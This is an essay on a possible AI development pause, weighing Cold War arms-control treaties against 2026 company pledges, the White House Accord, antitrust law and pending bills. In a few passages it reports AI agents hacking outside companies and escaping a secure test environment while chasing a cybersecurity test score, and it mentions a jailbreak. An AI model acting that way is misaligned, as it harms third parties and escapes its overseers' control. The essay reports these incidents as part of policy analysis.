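The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 is probably the closest governments have come to the voluntary pause that some people want for AI. That summer, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how, the day after the scientists finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried through some last tests in September and October, then stopped for almost three years.

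The nuclear testing moratorium never became a treaty. It formally lapsed at the end of 1959, and Eisenhower promised only to give notice before testing again. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. By 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume testing, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. But the Soviet Union announced first, on 30 August, that it would resume, which took the US government completely by surprise. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* reports that the Soviet Union then carried out 30 tests within 60 days, with more explosive power than all previous tests combined. The United States resumed within two weeks, but only with small underground tests, and was not ready for a full series until the following spring.

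The Soviet Union could prepare these tests without breaking a promise, because the moratorium covered only explosions. During a pause in AI, a country could likewise collect chips and develop algorithms on small models. If the pause collapsed, the country that had prepared best could gain far more than a few months of test results.

The negotiators failed to agree on a permanent ban mainly because they disagreed about inspections. Underground tests can look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. American scientists also calculated that testing in a huge underground cavity might reduce the signal to a hundredth of its usual strength. The United States asked for about 20 visits a year and eventually came down to seven, while the Soviet Union never offered more than three. Some participants thought five was the obvious compromise,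 but neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose it. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", which illustrates the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests with its own instruments. Underground tests remained legal and, as the Arms Control Association notes, continued for three more decades. France and China refused to sign. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which the public feared most, but did little to slow the development of new weapons.

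Both superpowers also tolerated small violations. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive dust that drifted abroad, and the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" not to criticise each other publicly for it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington often ignores violations to protect the negotiating process. Tolerating the leaks carried little risk because they gave nobody a military advantage, whereas ignoring a secret attempt to build superintelligence could be a fatal mistake.

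### Weapons that are easy to hide

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The superpowers seemed to give up little by joining, because President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969 and both countries had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The convention did not provide for routine inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

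The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and foreign experts could not settle the question until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that Soviet scientists had not believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons and had assumed the Americans were cheating too. A weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, and forbidden AI research could be just as hard to recognise from outside.

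The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to have nuclear weapons but commits them to negotiate on disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire any, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that these members do not divert material to weapons, but Iraq still hid a weapons programme from them until 1991. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

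Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but more than half a century later only nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves only part of the credit, since American and Soviet protection gave many allies less reason to build their own. The treaty also required the least from countries that already had nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would require the countries with the most dangerous AI to stop first. If they did, a similar treaty could help them keep other countries from catching up.

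### Treaties that enforce themselves

There is no world government to punish a country for breaking its promises, so the members of a treaty have to find it worthwhile to stay in and to punish one another. Scott Barrett, the economist who ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg, calls such a treaty self-enforcing. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), he argues that an effective climate treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply, and require large changes from them. Negotiators can easily meet one or two of these conditions by giving up another. For example, almost every country will join a treaty that requires nothing.

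Barrett thinks the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, failed on all three. The United States stayed out. Canada joined, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target. A country that missed its target had to impose the main penalty on itself. If it emitted 100 tonnes too much, it was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could demand a generous new limit before agreeing to take part in that period, or miss the target again.

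The Montreal Protocol of 1987 worked much better. Twenty-four countries initially agreed to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, all UN members later ratified the agreement, and the world had phased out CFCs by 2010. The treaty barred members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside it. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer customers, so staying out became more expensive. The threat of a trade ban was credible because members wanted to prevent CFC production from moving abroad, and they never had to carry it out.

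Poorer countries got more time and a fund to cover their costs, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. India, which was planning to make more CFCs, resisted at first, according to *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* from Inside Climate News. The chemical companies that made CFCs had less reason to resist, because they were also the best placed to make the substitutes that the treaty created a market for.

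The problem was also unusually easy to solve. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that people could understand the danger of skin cancer, scientists agreed about the cause, and most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs. Some influential countries would have gained even if they had acted alone.

Members of an AI treaty could copy the trade measures by refusing to sell advanced chips to countries outside it. But a country that expects superintelligence to make it dominant may accept great economic harm to get it, and Barrett warns that threats usually become less credible as they become more severe. Substitutes could help more. If Aguirre is right that tool AI would provide most of the benefits, today's AI companies could sell that instead of AGI, but they would have to believe he is right before they gave up their plans to build AGI.

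### What a few cases can show

These cases don't establish how likely an AI agreement is to succeed, because they are few and famous, and most of the military ones involve the same two countries. A list of treaties also leaves out rivals who never opened serious talks. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch episode as a single observation, which one large shock could have changed. They cite a historian who suggested that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

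The causes are also hard to separate. Coe and Vaynman's theory fits the cases they examine, but they chose those cases and judged how dangerous inspections would have been in each. Domestic politics could also explain some of the same failures. Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his political credit with his colleagues by offering three inspections, and Kennedy faced opposition from the military and Congress.

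A few cases can still disprove sweeping claims. Under the INF Treaty, deeply hostile governments destroyed working weapons and let each other's inspectors watch. The Soviet biological programme shows that a signature without inspections can be worthless. A wider set of cases in War on the Rocks includes agreements that countries made in tense times, so good relations are not essential.

### How AI compares

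The table compares these cases with a halt that would keep AI weak. The entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Main parties | Visibility of cheating | Value given up | Substitutes | Agreement about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 5 countries | High | Medium | Cruisers, aircraft | Broad, mostly about cost |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | 2 rivals | Low without inspectors | Very high | None for the bomb | Broad, but rivals feared each other more |
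| Test moratorium, 1958 | 3 countries | High, except underground | Medium | Few | Broad on fallout |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | 3 countries | High | Low | Underground tests | Broad on fallout |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Dozens of countries | Medium, with inspectors | High for some | Allies' protection, civilian reactors | Broad |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 2 rivals and many others | Low | Low | Nuclear weapons | Broad |
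| SALT I, 1972 | 2 countries | High | Low | More warheads per missile | Broad |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 2 countries | Medium, with inspectors | Low | Other missiles | Broad |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 24 countries at first | Medium | Low | New chemicals | Strong |
| Halt at weak AI | 2 leading countries, several companies | Low without inspectors | Very high | Weaker AI tools | Disputed |

An AI treaty has the advantage of needing few parties. The models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) imply that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource, but the United States and China have nearly all the leading AI developers. Frontier training also depends on advanced chips that very few companies can make, much as a nuclear bomb depends on uranium or plutonium. A treaty could therefore cover most of the danger without every government's consent.

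Inspections might also be easier in some respects. Coe and Vaynman expect them to be least threatening at sites that civilian companies own, in countries where much is already public. Many American data centres fit that description, though fewer Chinese ones do. But a spy who copies the weights of an AI model can run it immediately on suitable chips, whereas an inspector who learns where a missile factory is still can't make the missile. Inspectors would therefore need something like the INF sensor, which let them check one thing and revealed little else.

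AI is also worth far more to civilians than most of the things governments have given up. Atomic energy had hardly any commercial use in 1946, while AI already earns money across the economy. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this conflict between limiting a technology's military uses and keeping its civilian ones. A capability cap on all developers would at least spare inspectors from telling military and civilian uses apart. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar solution for the 1920s. The great powers could have made mechanised armies much easier to detect by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the ban would have done too much economic damage.

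Nuclear powers could also accept limits because once a country could survive an attack and still destroy its enemy, another hundred missiles added little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being strategically useful. A government that freezes AI at a weak level therefore gives up much more potential power than one that freezes an already enormous nuclear arsenal, and has more to fear from a rival that cheats.

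The two governments would also have to agree that superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify slowing down. After Hiroshima, nobody had to argue that atomic bombs could destroy cities, and scientists could measure fallout and the loss of ozone. AI researchers still disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely. A serious but limited accident might persuade more people. In 1954, fallout from an American test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to one man's death, which helped turn public opinion against testing. The Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed nine years later.

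## What AI companies have pledged and done

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no lab could be confident the others would pause too. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

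### Promises to stop

Some companies wrote conditions for stopping into their safety policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that each company would set for itself.

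Two leading companies later loosened their policies. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In early 2026, Anthropic replaced its original commitment with one that depends on its lead over other developers. Version 3 of its policy requires it to delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a lead.

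Both changes follow the logic of the payoff tables. They also mean the policies would restrain a company least in a close race, when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most corner-cutting.

### Calls for a brake in the summer of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement that returned to the idea of stopping. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic warned that AI systems might achieve recursive self-improvement within two years. It also conceded that current trends might level off.

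Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily stop if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It would not stop alone, because that would only change which company was in front. In a passage that Quartz (2026) quotes, Anthropic explained that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a company that continued while the others paused could take the lead.

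Anthropic wrote that a pause would be credible only if several well-funded labs in more than one country stopped under the same conditions and could check on one another. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. Agreeing on these terms in advance would answer part of Irving's objection about ambiguous evidence. But Anthropic left the terms to later talks, which it said it would work on organising in the coming months.

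OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, saying that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

In July, employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that society might need the option to gain time, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. A copy of the signatory list saved on 28 July by GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By September there were 1,386. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a vice president for AI safety at Google.

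The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague", which may be why so many people from competing companies could sign it. Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow down the race in order to survive, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

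By then a frontier company had already paused training because of an accident. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Their targets included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause model training. Altman had been a leading supporter of faster AI development, but he now said the industry might have to pace itself to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

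Anthropic also made temporary changes to its pace, which it announced around the beginning of September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions", and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. A rival has little reason to match a slowdown if it cannot see how large the slowdown is or when it will end.

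### Amodei's plan and the White House Accord

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a plan in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, lasting access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
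3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and considers the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about the pace of development. The second step would actually slow the industry down, and no company can take it alone.

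The other companies responded within hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed working through. OpenAI also promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

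This was much faster than most negotiations between states, but the executives had agreed on very little. Making a pledge was easy, as it was in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. The executives had not settled the harder questions of how much they would slow down and who would decide when a company was going too fast.

A joint document followed on 29 September, when President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

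- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

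A company could satisfy all four layers while training new models as fast as its chips allow. The accord could slow a company indirectly if an auditor found a serious fault and the board insisted on fixing it before training continued. But it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and according to the text, the measures might one day become law.

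*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed the accord was only "a start", while Sacks, who had not wanted a slowdown, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. On the same day, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. During Altman's speech, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

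### What has slowed down since September

In September, OpenAI stopped training for a second time. Its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment, Fortune reported. The company had also acted after a failure in July.

Anthropic's next delay was planned. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees moved to safety work. The company slowed its work but continued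 smaller-scale research.

Anthropic also began to limit how quickly its models can help build their successors. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much longer the company would wait if its rivals had to do the same. The proposed law would also require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators and a slower pace at the frontier.

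The other companies have done less, at least in public. OpenAI paused training twice and made a promise about evaluators. Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord, but there is no public sign that any of them has delayed a frontier model to slow the race. The four largest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, but almost three months later each could still lift any limit on its speed by itself.

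Even Anthropic's delay is far from the proposal to stay with weak systems, because the company still intends to train a stronger model in January. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. For now, then, the burden of proof is on those who want to stop, whereas the proposal would put it on developers.

### Why companies say they cannot stop alone

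The companies' main reason for not slowing down is the one in the payoff tables, that a less careful rival would take the lead. Anthropic wrote in June that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. The argument is convenient because every company can believe it is more careful than its competitors. Felstead makes this point about the whole industry, arguing that a lab that believes this will always conclude that it should keep going.

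How long a company can wait depends on its lead. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would use up half its lead in a six-week delay. If all the American companies slowed down together, the limit would be their lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He warned in September that if they slowed by more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

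By this reasoning, American companies could agree to wait for a year at most unless China joined them. They may be able to wait somewhat longer, because in Gan's example a follower who mostly learns from the leader slows down when the leader stops. American export controls on chips, which Amodei wants to keep, could also slow China down. But neither effect would give the companies the decades that MIRI thinks the work might need.

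Investors add to the pressure. Basu cites reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus for a public share sale set out a path to a value above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. A company that falls behind may find it harder to raise money for chips, and then fall further behind. Altman has tried to reduce this pressure by putting off OpenAI's public share sale, though private investors also expect a return. He said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company.

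Amodei has long argued that one company can improve the others by example, which he calls a "race to the top". He describes asking people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This could work for embedded evaluators, which slow a company down only a little. It would probably work less well for long delays, because a rival that ignores the example gains more the longer the delay lasts.

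The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence in order to lead by example, which pushes its rivals to race too. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. He also says that leading by example works to some extent for a company in second place, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to be first.

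### Antitrust law

American companies also say that antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal regardless of justification. Felstead points out that a joint pause has the form of an agreement to limit output, since competitors would promise one another not to develop or release products.

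The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes when the danger is under control. There are several ways to arrange this:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | What holds rivals back |
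|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Public pressure |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Medium | Their contracts with the auditor |
| The companies sign an agreement with one another | High | The agreement itself |

A pause is more likely to hold if AI companies commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating, but each of these steps also helps a plaintiff prove that the companies made an illegal agreement.

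A court that applied the rule of reason might still reject safety as a defence. When an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, the Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the market. But a company's lawyers must also consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. Felstead worries that this risk also deters cooperation that would clearly do good, such as joint safety testing.

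Four consumers filed the first lawsuit six days after Amodei's essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, claiming that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs say this reduced the value of their subscriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

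Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint contains no leaked documents and rests almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's remark as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

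The case may well fail, because the plaintiffs would have to show that the executives agreed to do something, and several executives praising the same essay is not necessarily an agreement. The case still gives every company's lawyers a reason to keep statements about pace vague, which makes it harder for companies to learn what their rivals will do.

Altman is right that companies can do a great deal without an exemption. Each can delay its own models, give evaluators access and publish what it finds. Anthropic needed nobody's permission for its six-week delay. But a company cannot safely agree with a rival that both will stay below some speed, and companies in an assurance game may need such an agreement. Altman's position therefore applies better to safety work that companies can do separately than to a joint limit on speed.

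Government officials have criticized the idea of an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. The Trump administration has also criticized the request, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 says the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, although Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow one.

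The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts in November, and most of them also opposed an exemption. Many wanted guidance from the authorities instead. In the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), some suggest business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it views a plan before they carry it out. One contributor warns that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition.

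Such a letter would help, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like the four consumers. Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop at certain capability levels, companies that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. But he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

### The charge of regulatory capture

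Critics explain all of this as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules of their industry to suit themselves. Established companies can use strict rules to keep newcomers out. Ferguson accused AI companies of asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's fears conveniently crush his competition. Fudan University's commentary points out that, only days before its June report, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

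On the evening of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". According to The AI Daily Brief, critics of the July statement had similarly asked why an industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

Anthropic has since passed part of that test. Six weeks is a significant loss of time in a race where the leaders are a few months apart, and it brought no new rule that would hinder competitors. Amodei's legal proposals also include two positions that a company looking for protection would probably leave out. He wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he says that obeying AI regulations should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety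 measures are woefully inadequate, strongly agrees with both.

The July statement is harder to explain as a bid for protection. Many of the signatories work for companies that compete fiercely with Anthropic, and most of them signed by name. Many also own shares, so a slowdown could cost them money. But employees can be sincere while their employers use the same cause to gain an advantage, and neither motive is evidence of whether a slowdown is a good idea.

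The critics have a stronger case about the effects of a speed limit. A limit that binds only frontier developers lets small companies catch up, so it does not necessarily protect the leaders from them. But once a newcomer reached the frontier, the limit would stop it from overtaking the leaders, and the companies' ranking could stay roughly as it was when the limit began. The leaders would find this easier to accept than the companies behind them, as in Roussel and colleagues' model.

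## What governments have done about a slowdown

Most of the companies' plans end with a request to governments, which can set rules for every developer in their country and negotiate with other countries. A global slowdown would require at least the United States and China to take part. This section assesses whether each step they have taken limits how fast developers can build more capable models, because a company can comply with rules on testing or reporting, or take part in talks, without slowing down.

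### Early access to American models

In the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug". Just Security reports that Trump was due to sign an order on AI in May but pulled the draft hours before the ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in the race with China. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes Trump as saying he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead".

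The US president signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It deals mainly with hacking. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

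Even if every company took part, the order would delay a release by about a month and would not limit training. It also would not cover the kind of progress that worries Amodei most, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

### Two models withdrawn in a day

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government took a much stronger measure. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required an export licence before any foreign national could use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to block only foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone.

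Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials seemed worried about a jailbreak, a method of bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

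So a government can take a frontier model away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, without a new law. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But the letter stopped the use of two finished models and did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones. It worked because Anthropic, an American company, obeyed an order it disagreed with.

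The legal basis may not hold either. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada has sued. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because officials had no agreed threshold for danger, and suggests they may have wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Foreign governments could hardly rely on a restriction like this as a commitment to slow down, since Washington imposed it without warning and lifted it in less than three weeks.

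The government has kept its influence over releases. Lawfare (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". In early December, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire the outside safety auditors promised in the White House Accord. These measures all concern release and testing.

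### Bills in Congress

Trump resisted calls for more oversight in September, even though Amodei, Altman and Musk were among those making them. Congress had done little by then, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus there. Several members have since proposed bills that would limit the pace of AI development, but none is law.

| Bill | Main provision | Effect on pace |
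|---|---|---|
| Data centre moratorium (Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez) | No new or upgraded AI data centres until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law | Limits the growth of compute |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a regulator has rules | Stops frontier development at first |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Ban on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist | Limits recursive self-improvement |
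| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government testers inside companies, with power to limit the growth of capabilities | Depends on the regulator |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Can delay releases |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent evaluation, with power to block dangerous models | Can block particular models |

The data centre bill dates from March and is the only one that directly targets hardware. Its moratorium would last until a new law expressly ended it, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. On its own, the bill would still let companies train better models in their existing data centres. It could do more if combined with a pause, because the growing stock of chips causes an agreement to fail in Gan's model.

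Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Of all the bills, it comes closest to the proposal to stay with weak systems. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. The ban would therefore begin at about human level, where Aguirre would also draw the line.

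Below that line, development would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then need its permission to work on "advanced" AI. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), the department could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology improves, which avoids the main weakness of a fixed FLOP threshold. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban.

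But the pause would end when the department was ready, and it could write rules long before anyone had solved alignment. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it.

Representative Ro Khanna plans a narrower measure, a bill that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

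The SAFE AI Act is the most promising route to a limit on how fast AI advances, mainly because one of its three sponsors is a Republican. The sponsors released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a discussion draft. The bill would let the government's AI testing centre require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on inputs such as compute. The centre could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider it the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development.

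They also identify the bill's biggest weakness, which is its delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. By then the two years in Anthropic's June warning about recursive self-improvement would be over, so the measures could take effect just after the development they are meant to slow.

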